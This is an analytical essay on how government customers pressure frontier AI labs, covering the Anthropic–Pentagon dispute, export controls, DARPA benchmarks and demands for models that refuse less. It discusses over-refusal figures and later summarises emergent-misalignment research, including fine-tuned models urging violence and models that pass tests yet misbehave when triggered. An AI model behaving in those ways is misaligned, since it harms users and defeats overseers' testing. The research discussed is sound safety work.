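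How far the Pentagon can steer a lab depends largely on which court is right about its motive. If it punished only the refusal, a lab that signs the contract can criticise military AI freely. If it punished the criticism, its hold extends to what a lab publishes and what its executives say in interviews. Lin cited 38 people working in AI who feared the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers.

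On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to do so. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing, because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

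### Who depended on whom?

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In a memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". By May the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies for its classified networks.

Some agencies found Claude easy to replace. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the General Services Administration suspended it from a platform that offered agencies a choice of models. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. One leading model can apparently replace another at short notice for drafting letters or summarising documents.

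The Pentagon gave itself longer. On 5 March its chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by the beginning of September. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. The government would not have needed that threat if it could easily have done without Claude. Some delay is normal for software in a classified system, though, because any replacement needs testing and approval.

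Accounts differ on how completely the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company and began removing Claude. In the California case, government lawyers argued that Anthropic hadn't yet lost its federal contracts. Judge Lin said this was because her injunction had restored the earlier situation.

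Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic briefed officials on it before releasing it to selected organisations in April. According to news reports that month, the NSA and NASA were starting to use it. Amodei also met senior White House officials to discuss working together. Michael himself had emailed Amodei the day after the designation that "we are very close here".

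Lin took all this as evidence that nobody in the government really believed Anthropic was a saboteur. It also shows that the customer had less power than its language suggested. A lab has some hold over the state if it has a model the state badly wants and can't yet get elsewhere, but only until a rival catches up, which in 2026 often took a few months.

Anthropic had far less control over the Pentagon's operations than Michael feared when he warned in a memo that it could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a battle. The company couldn't see what Pentagon users typed or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the two limits were written promises that it had no technical means of enforcing. The government eventually dropped the argument about interference during operations and warned instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model, although the Pentagon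 tests each new model and decides whether to install it.

The pressure did not get the Pentagon what it had asked for. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during ordinary bargaining, before anyone mentioned supply chain risk, and gave up nothing more after the ultimatum. The threat may have had more effect on other labs, which could see the consequences of refusing. OpenAI's quick signature is weak evidence of that, because the company had already accepted a Pentagon contract in 2025 and had an obvious commercial reason to take a rival's place.

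The designation's cost to Anthropic is also uncertain. Government lawyers cited news reports that the company's revenue grew between April and June. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting Anthropic at the time. But the D.C. Circuit had left the exclusion from Pentagon work in force throughout those months. If revenue grew anyway, Anthropic could survive that exclusion, and most of the billions it feared losing must have been at risk from the wider ban.

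### Powers that need no contract

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. At about the same time, OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats these events as a licensing system in practice. An executive order that month had called only for a voluntary framework, in which labs would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

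Nineteen days is about 5 percent of a year, so a lab that made half its revenue from two models would lose about 2.6 percent of a year's revenue if both were unavailable for that long and their customers bought nothing else. That is thirteen times the share of revenue OpenAI could earn from its Pentagon contract. Many customers would presumably use an older model, making the real loss smaller, but they might also start to doubt whether they could rely on a supplier whose best products can suddenly become unavailable.

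The government needed no contract with Anthropic to do this. Bell Laboratories worried about a similar power in 1948, when the military could have classified the transistor without having paid for it. Every frontier lab has public customers, because training the largest models costs more than any government contract has paid so far. A lab without such customers would have less to fear from a withdrawal.

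The state has asked labs to limit their cryptography research instead of ordering them to. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg summarised the story in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*.

Accounts differ on what the labs did next. VandeHei's report, which also covered Google, left it unclear whether every lab had stopped. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause. In it, the companies said that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.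 A lab could have paused some of its work without announcing it, and Google didn't sign the statement.

The labs therefore seem to have given the NSA part of what it wanted, but not all of this should be credited to the NSA's influence. A company that has just found a way to weaken encryption has good reasons of its own to keep the details from criminals, and both labs already restricted dangerous uses of their models. The pause is a better test of that influence, because a lab racing its rivals would be unlikely to pause unprompted. If either lab did stop, the request changed the direction of its research. There is not yet evidence that the Pentagon's contracts have done the same.

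### Customer or regulator?

Lin had to decide whether the government had treated Anthropic as a customer or as a ruler. American courts give agencies more freedom to respond to what their own employees and contractors say, because an agency has to get its work done. That freedom covers ending a contract or refusing to award one. Lin held that it didn't cover the measures against Anthropic, calling them an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power". An ordinary customer can stop buying, but it can't bar a company from every federal agency or tell thousands of other firms to stop dealing with it.

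The D.C. Circuit, which reviewed only the exclusion from the supply chain, found that the dispute was fundamentally about a contract. That is a reasonable view of the exclusion, since large private customers also tell their suppliers what to put in a product, as a Minuteman contractor did with its list of preferred parts. The Pentagon differs from a private customer mainly in the official label it can attach, which may frighten companies that the exclusion doesn't cover.

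| Lever | Kind of power | Does the lab have to sell to the state? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to buy | Customer's | Yes | Both courts left the Pentagon free to do this |
| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain | Mostly a customer's | No, but it hurts most if the lab or its clients do Pentagon work | Upheld in September; rehearing request pending in late November |
| Ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Regulator's | No | The government conceded it had no legal basis |
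| Defense Production Act | Regulator's | No | Hegseth raised it but chose the designation |
| Export controls | Regulator's | No | Two models unavailable for 19 days |
| Request to pause research | Neither; the labs could decline | No | Both labs restricted access and announced no pause |

In Anthropic's case the same people had both kinds of power. The Pentagon's rules required its under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract, and Lin held that this broke the rules. The government replied that a reorganisation had made his office responsible for AI. Even so, a negotiator who can declare the other side a security risk has a bargaining tool that no commercial buyer has.

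Holding a contract probably does expose a lab more to some of these levers. The D.C. Circuit relied on the risk of leaving Claude inside the Pentagon's systems and on a dispute over an actual operation. Neither would have existed if Anthropic had never sold to the military. Negotiating a contract also forces a lab to state its limits, and the government can punish a written refusal more easily than an untested policy.

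But Anthropic's largest exposure came from other companies' contracts. A lab could turn down every defence contract and still have customers, such as aircraft makers, cloud providers and consultancies, that want to keep their own Pentagon work. Export controls would also apply to it. A contract may offer some protection, because officials who depend on a model have a reason to argue against cutting it off. Anthropic seems to have gained supporters in government because of Mythos while the Pentagon was calling the company a threat.

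It is hard to test which effect is larger. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all accepted Pentagon contracts in 2025, which leaves hardly any American frontier lab without one for comparison. The two labs with the clearest records in 2026 also differed in many ways besides their contracts. Anthropic refused the any-lawful-use term and lost its best models for nearly three weeks. OpenAI accepted the term and still held back a model when the government asked. That suggests signing didn't free OpenAI from the government's wishes, though the government may have conveyed them more politely.

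## Can a customer change the goals AI models are trained towards?

The "goals" of AI can mean what a lab chooses to build, what researchers measure, or what behaviour training rewards in a model. A customer might change one of these without changing the others. The NSA was trying to change what labs worked on when it asked them to pause their cryptography research. The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI announced soon afterwards concern what their models will help users do.

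Developers reward a behaviour in training by scoring a model's answers, either themselves or with a program, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A customer could influence that scoring whether or not the model ends up with goals like a person's. Labs can train only towards what they can score, so it matters who chooses the measure. In speech recognition, the Pentagon's research agency chose the measure almost forty years ago.

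### DARPA's shared tests

By the mid-1980s an AI boom had turned to bust. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that researchers had kept telling funders they had solved the last set of problems, then asking for money to work on harder ones. Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted funding for speech and language research on the condition that teams attempt the same task and have an outside tester score them regularly. Church and Hestness think no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

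The National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, ran the tests. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* describes a plan to use both recorded speech and live speakers. BBN, which had built the ARPANET's packet switches, took part in the early rounds along with Carnegie Mellon University, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the research institute SRI.

The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate. Suppose someone says "move the ship to the north port" and the computer writes "move a ship to north sea port". It has substituted "a" for "the", deleted the second "the" and inserted "sea". With S substitutions, D deletions and I insertions in a sentence of N words,

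word error rate = (S + D + I) / N = (1 + 1 + 1) / 7 = 43%

The formula counts every word equally, so a computer that drops "not" from an order gets the same score as one that drops "the".

Neither side liked the tests at first. Some people at the Defense Department said that no amount of measuring would turn water into gasoline, and researchers complained of being back in first grade. But the scores made it harder to exaggerate and let funders see progress from year to year. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, and other groups joined in without DARPA money. Few computational linguistics papers had a section evaluating their results in the early 1990s, but nearly all did ten years later.

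Critics complained that the scores also discouraged new ideas. Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, pointed out that researchers had spent years tuning the leading methods, so almost any really new one would do worse at first. A funder who compares methods every year will probably drop a new one with a 15 percent error rate when a mature one has 10 percent, even if the new one might reach 5 percent after several years of work.

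Church and Hestness support testing but regret that it led reviewers to care more about numbers than about why a method worked, and that the field lost much of its connection with linguistics. They also describe "Godfrey's gap", named after a researcher who noticed that systems did much better on standard tests than on the tasks their sponsors cared about. The gap has lasted. In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) doubted that the very low error rates companies reported on standard recordings would hold for real conversation.

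Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, make the broadest charge, that test scores helped narrow AI research to ever larger deep learning models, the kind that frontier labs now build. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises their reasoning. More computing power reliably raises a deep learning model's score, so a young researcher who needs a high score does best to improve a proven method, and several older approaches faded quickly after about 2014. They could also have faded because deep learning was better at what people wanted, in which case the tests revealed the better method and didn't distort the research.

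It is unclear how much credit DARPA deserves for this. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) holds that the agency had the authority and money to make shared tests the norm. But researchers working on document search had used such tests since the 1960s, and Church and Hestness add that data was becoming much easier to get by the 1990s. Scoring would probably have spread without DARPA, though perhaps later. Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered earlier DARPA grants as "patient money" with no required results. One of them blamed the change on Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, fourteen years after the first speech tests. Both dates may be right if scoring started in a few programmes and only later became a general condition of funding.

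DARPA funded research rather than buying a finished product, though Church and Hestness compare it to an estate agent who brings researchers together with buyers in the Defense Department. It decided what counted as success and left the method open, as the armed services did when they bought the first integrated circuits. A frontier lab's customer could do the same by choosing a test for its models, without seeing how the lab trains them.

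### Models that refuse less

A model's refusal rate, the percentage of requests it declines, is as easy to compute as a word error rate. Government customers have shown interest in lowering it.

Anthropic publicly introduced its Claude Gov models in June 2025 (Nextgov/FCW, *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025). In its announcement, Anthropic said that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", that it had built them based on direct feedback from customers, and that it had put them through the same safety testing as its other models.

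This is the clearest public case of a lab changing a model's behaviour for a state customer, and the change seems reasonable. If a member of the public pastes a top secret document into a chatbot, someone has probably leaked it, whereas an intelligence analyst may need help with the same document for work. However, Anthropic didn't publish refusal rates for the two kinds of model or say how much of the difference came from training and how much from instructions and filters around the model.

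Other labs now supply special versions too. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes "government-tuned" models that had recently come online on GenAI.mil. One official told her that Claude could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents or connect the model to an inbox, rather than the model's refusals.

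Public tests disagree wildly about how often ordinary models refuse military requests.

| Test | What it asks | Refusal rates |
|---|---|---|
| EdgeRunner AI's test | 221 queries that US Army veterans thought a model might consider unsafe | 26% to 98% for 31 public models |
| *WARBENCH* | Military decisions with legal limits | 4% to 18% for five leading models |
| *ARMOR 2025* | Questions on matters such as rules of engagement and the treatment of detainees | At most about 2% |

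In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models, argue that closed military models should never refuse. They tested models on queries chosen because they were likely to cause refusals. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) found few refusals but warns that they tend to cluster around high-stakes questions. GPT-5 Mini, which was tested in both studies, refused 95 percent of the veterans' queries in the EdgeRunner study, while no model in *ARMOR 2025* had a refusal rate close to that. A contract that demanded few refusals without naming a test would therefore be hard to enforce, because a lab could pass one test and fail another.

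A refusal rate also doesn't distinguish mistaken refusals from justified ones. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 requests are for help with something unlawful. A model that refuses those 20 and wrongly refuses 30 others has a refusal rate of 5 percent. A model that refuses nothing has a rate of zero, which looks better even though it helped with all 20 unlawful requests.

*WARBENCH* (2026) tried to measure refusal and legal compliance separately by scoring how well models obeyed the law when they did answer. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8 percent of requests and scored 92 percent for compliance, while GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 percent and scored about 89 percent. *WARBENCH* concludes that refusals and compliance are "completely decoupled". That looks too strong, because the two of the five models that refused least, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, also complied least. The results don't rule out a link,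 though five models are too few to establish one.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in a document obtained through The Intercept's lawsuit over the labs' contracts. The phrase appears in P00003, a version of OpenAI's contract that expanded the 2025 deal. According to a separate document, OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February 2026 to accept an expanded P00003.

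OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. A spokesperson said the document seemed to be an early Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also says the final contract doesn't contain the phrase.

There are reasons to doubt this account. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only final, signed contracts, explicitly excluding drafts, and none of the released documents is labeled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. A Pentagon official then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the actual contract.

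An agency can release the wrong file by mistake, and a lawyer who relied on that file would have repeated the mistake. The signature page doesn't settle whether this happened, because two versions could have had the same label. Outsiders can't tell who is right unless somebody releases the complete signed contract.

According to both accounts, the Pentagon wanted the phrase. A state customer tried to specify how a frontier model should behave, as the Air Force once specified what transistors had to withstand in a missile. If OpenAI's account is correct, it was able to refuse that part and keep the contract, with only a tiny share of its revenue at stake. Even if the signed contract included the phrase, the Pentagon was asking for a special military version, so the document is not evidence that OpenAI changed how it trained ChatGPT.

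### Federal rules on "unbiased" AI

A second set of demands concerns models' answers about facts and politics. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which means answering factual questions truthfully, putting historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledging uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality, which means not slanting answers towards what the order calls ideological dogmas, with diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

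Under the order, contracts must make the supplier pay to shut down a model if the agency ends the deal because the supplier broke these rules and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, so it applies most directly to civilian agencies.

These rules are a mandate, like the old requirements for COBOL and Ada, but much vaguer. A tester can check whether a compiler accepts a standard program, but people who disagree about politics will also disagree about whether an answer is neutral, and the order sets no score that a model has to reach. Suppliers can show that they comply by disclosing documents such as a model's standing instructions, specifications and test results. A lab could therefore satisfy an agency by changing the instructions for a government version,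 without any new training.

The demand for neutrality could still change the general model more easily than a demand for fewer refusals on classified material. Most customers want accurate answers, and many would like political balance, so a lab that improved either for an agency would have little reason to limit the improvement to that agency's model. The government's influence would also be hard to identify afterwards, because labs were already working on accuracy and political bias before the order.

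### From a special version to the general one

Church and Hestness note that training one large model and adapting it slightly for each use spreads the training cost over many customers. A lab that follows this logic will make its government version from its general model. The government version could then influence the general model only by some other route.

| Route | Documented | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
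| Shared training data | Anthropic promised prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data | Labs put some of that data into general models |
| Shared tests | The 2025 agreements allowed the Pentagon to give labs test data | Labs use those tests to choose between versions of a general model |
| Reused methods | Anthropic made models that refuse less with classified material | It used the same method on its commercial models |
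| Staff | OpenAI has engineers working with the armed forces | They bring the military's priorities back to the people who train models |

Training data is probably the weakest route for secret material. A language model can repeat parts of what it learned, so no sensible agency would let a lab train a public model on classified documents. But a lab might reuse what a model learned from unclassified data, such as maintenance manuals or examples of cyberattacks, if its contract allowed this. Chinese face-recognition firms did so with police video.

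Tests could influence a general model without a lab training on any military data. Suppose a lab has to choose between two candidate models. Candidate A scores 90 on civilian tests and 60 on a military test, and candidate B scores 89 and 80. If the lab gives the military test a weight w and the civilian tests the rest, it prefers B when

20w > 1 × (1 − w), or w > 1/21, which is about 5 percent

Giving the Pentagon's tests a modest weight is enough to change which model everyone gets. But a lab that weighted tests by revenue would give the Pentagon's far less than 5 percent, and would choose A. Contracts obtained by The Intercept show that the Pentagon hoped to influence what the labs release, but nobody has shown that a lab changed a general release because of a military test.

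Reused methods are more plausible. A lab that learns to tell an analyst's legitimate request from a leaker's can use what it learned when doctors ask about poisons or security engineers ask about malware. The lab's engineers would carry that knowledge to their next project without copying any data. Labs also have commercial reasons to reduce unnecessary refusals, so an outsider who saw fewer refusals from a public model could not tell whether military work had helped.

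Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that OpenAI presents its cleared employees as a safeguard. Those employees could also carry the Pentagon's influence back to OpenAI's general model, though secrecy rules would limit this by stopping them from telling most colleagues what they had seen.

Anthropic's commercial model refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so whatever Anthropic had changed for its government customers had evidently not removed those refusals from that model. This is a small piece of evidence against much spillover from government models to commercial ones.

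### When narrow training changes broad behaviour

The routes above depend on somebody carrying something from one model to another. More alarmingly, training a model for one narrow purpose could unintentionally change how it behaves everywhere.

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For instance, it recommended violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

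*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in the controls, where the model was trained on secure code or on insecure code with an educational purpose. The model's apparent reason for writing insecure code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. About 20 percent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, compared with 6 percent on 48 questions they had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point to this gap as a likely sign of selection.

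Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the effect with other kinds of bad training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in subjects including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice in the same subjects did not produce the effect. The researchers also got the effect from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each.

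Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside the model that responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. One interpretation is that a model trained to give bad advice learns to imitate the sort of character who would give it. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), it took only 120 examples of secure code to bring the model trained on insecure code back to zero on OpenAI's measure of misalignment.

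Schreiber and Goldstein then tested 12 openly available models. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, compared the two, and repeated the procedure with a different random starting point. Only two models became clearly more misaligned both times, and three others did so once. Those two were the largest instruction-trained models in the group, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which makes the results less reassuring about frontier models. Misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping early, while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task.

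The measurements remain uncertain. *Position* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless preferences. After training on aesthetic ones, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9 percent) counted as misaligned, more than the 4 percent another team had found after training on insecure code. Perhaps even harmless training can make models misaligned, or perhaps the usual test labels too many odd answers as misaligned.

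In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a more careful test, with 3,202 questions on eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. It leaves out questions on the subject of the training. It also counts refusals and loss of ability separately, so that a model that has only become less cautious or less competent doesn't look malicious. Across eight models and 13 sets of bad training data, they found that two models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no change. The researchers consider the cause of emergent misalignment still unsettled.

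### Why this is not evidence about military tuning

Schreiber and Goldstein begin their paper by imagining a defence ministry that trains a model to refuse less and accidentally gets one that deceives and sabotages. They didn't test that scenario. Their models learned to write insecure code, which is different from learning to answer a soldier's question accurately.

A model can evidently lack refusals without becoming malicious in general. The closest thing to a test of this is a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before any bad training, it scored 7 percent on Wang and colleagues' measure of misalignment. Its bad answers were a serious fault, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but they came in only a few narrow areas.

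The educational control supports the same conclusion. An accurate answer to a military planner has an obvious legitimate purpose that the user understands, whereas bad medical advice harms a user who trusts it. If a model generalizes from the character that its training answers suggest, training on competent staff work might teach it to act like a conscientious officer. It might also teach it that killing is an ordinary part of the job. No published experiment distinguishes between these possibilities.

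When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers, a version of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary version. Removing refusals may therefore leave a model more vulnerable to a badly chosen reward later. They found no meaningful difference between the two versions with ordinary fine-tuning, and with both methods the damage came from rewarding or copying bad answers, not from the missing refusals.

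Labs can also change a government model without retraining it, by rewriting its instructions or loosening the filters around it. If they do train a separate model, any harm should stay in that model unless it spreads by one of the other routes. If it does stay there, the people at risk would be the military's own users and anyone affected by their decisions.

### What would settle it

Disclosure would be the easiest way to get answers. OpenAI or the Pentagon could release the signed version of P00003 with the passage on refusals visible. Labs could state whether they used any government data, test or scoring method to train or choose a general model. They could also give a government model and its public counterpart the same requests and publish the results, with separate figures for requests a model ought to refuse. Most of this would reveal no military secrets, although the test requests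 might have to stay private.

An experiment on military tuning would start with several copies of one model. Researchers would train one copy to answer lawful military questions accurately and another to answer civilian questions of the same length. They would train a third to give bad advice, to check that the test could detect emergent misalignment, and leave a fourth unchanged. If the military copy behaved worse than the civilian copy on unrelated questions, the military content would be the likely reason. Researchers could also train a fifth copy to answer unlawful requests as well as lawful ones, to separate the effect of answering more questions from the effect of obeying bad orders.

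To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in bad answers from 1 percent to 2 percent, the test would need about 2,300 independent answers from each copy. These would have to come from many questions, not the same eight asked hundreds of times, because answers to the same question tend to be similar. Researchers should also repeat the training several times and include large models, since small ones rarely showed the effect in Schreiber and Goldstein's study.

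They would also have to ask the questions in more than one setting. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined a common remedy, in which developers tell a model during training to play a malicious assistant, so that it links the bad behaviour to that instruction. The model then looks much safer in standard tests, but it can still misbehave when a harmless instruction resembles its training, for example by mentioning insecure code. A military model might likewise pass every civilian test but act differently when a request mentions a target or a mission.

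To find out whether customers influence general models, a lab would have to train or select one model with government tests and methods and another without them, then compare the two. This would be too expensive with a full frontier model, but a lab could use smaller models or repeat its final choice between candidates without the military scores. If it chose the same candidate, the military scores did not affect which model the public received.
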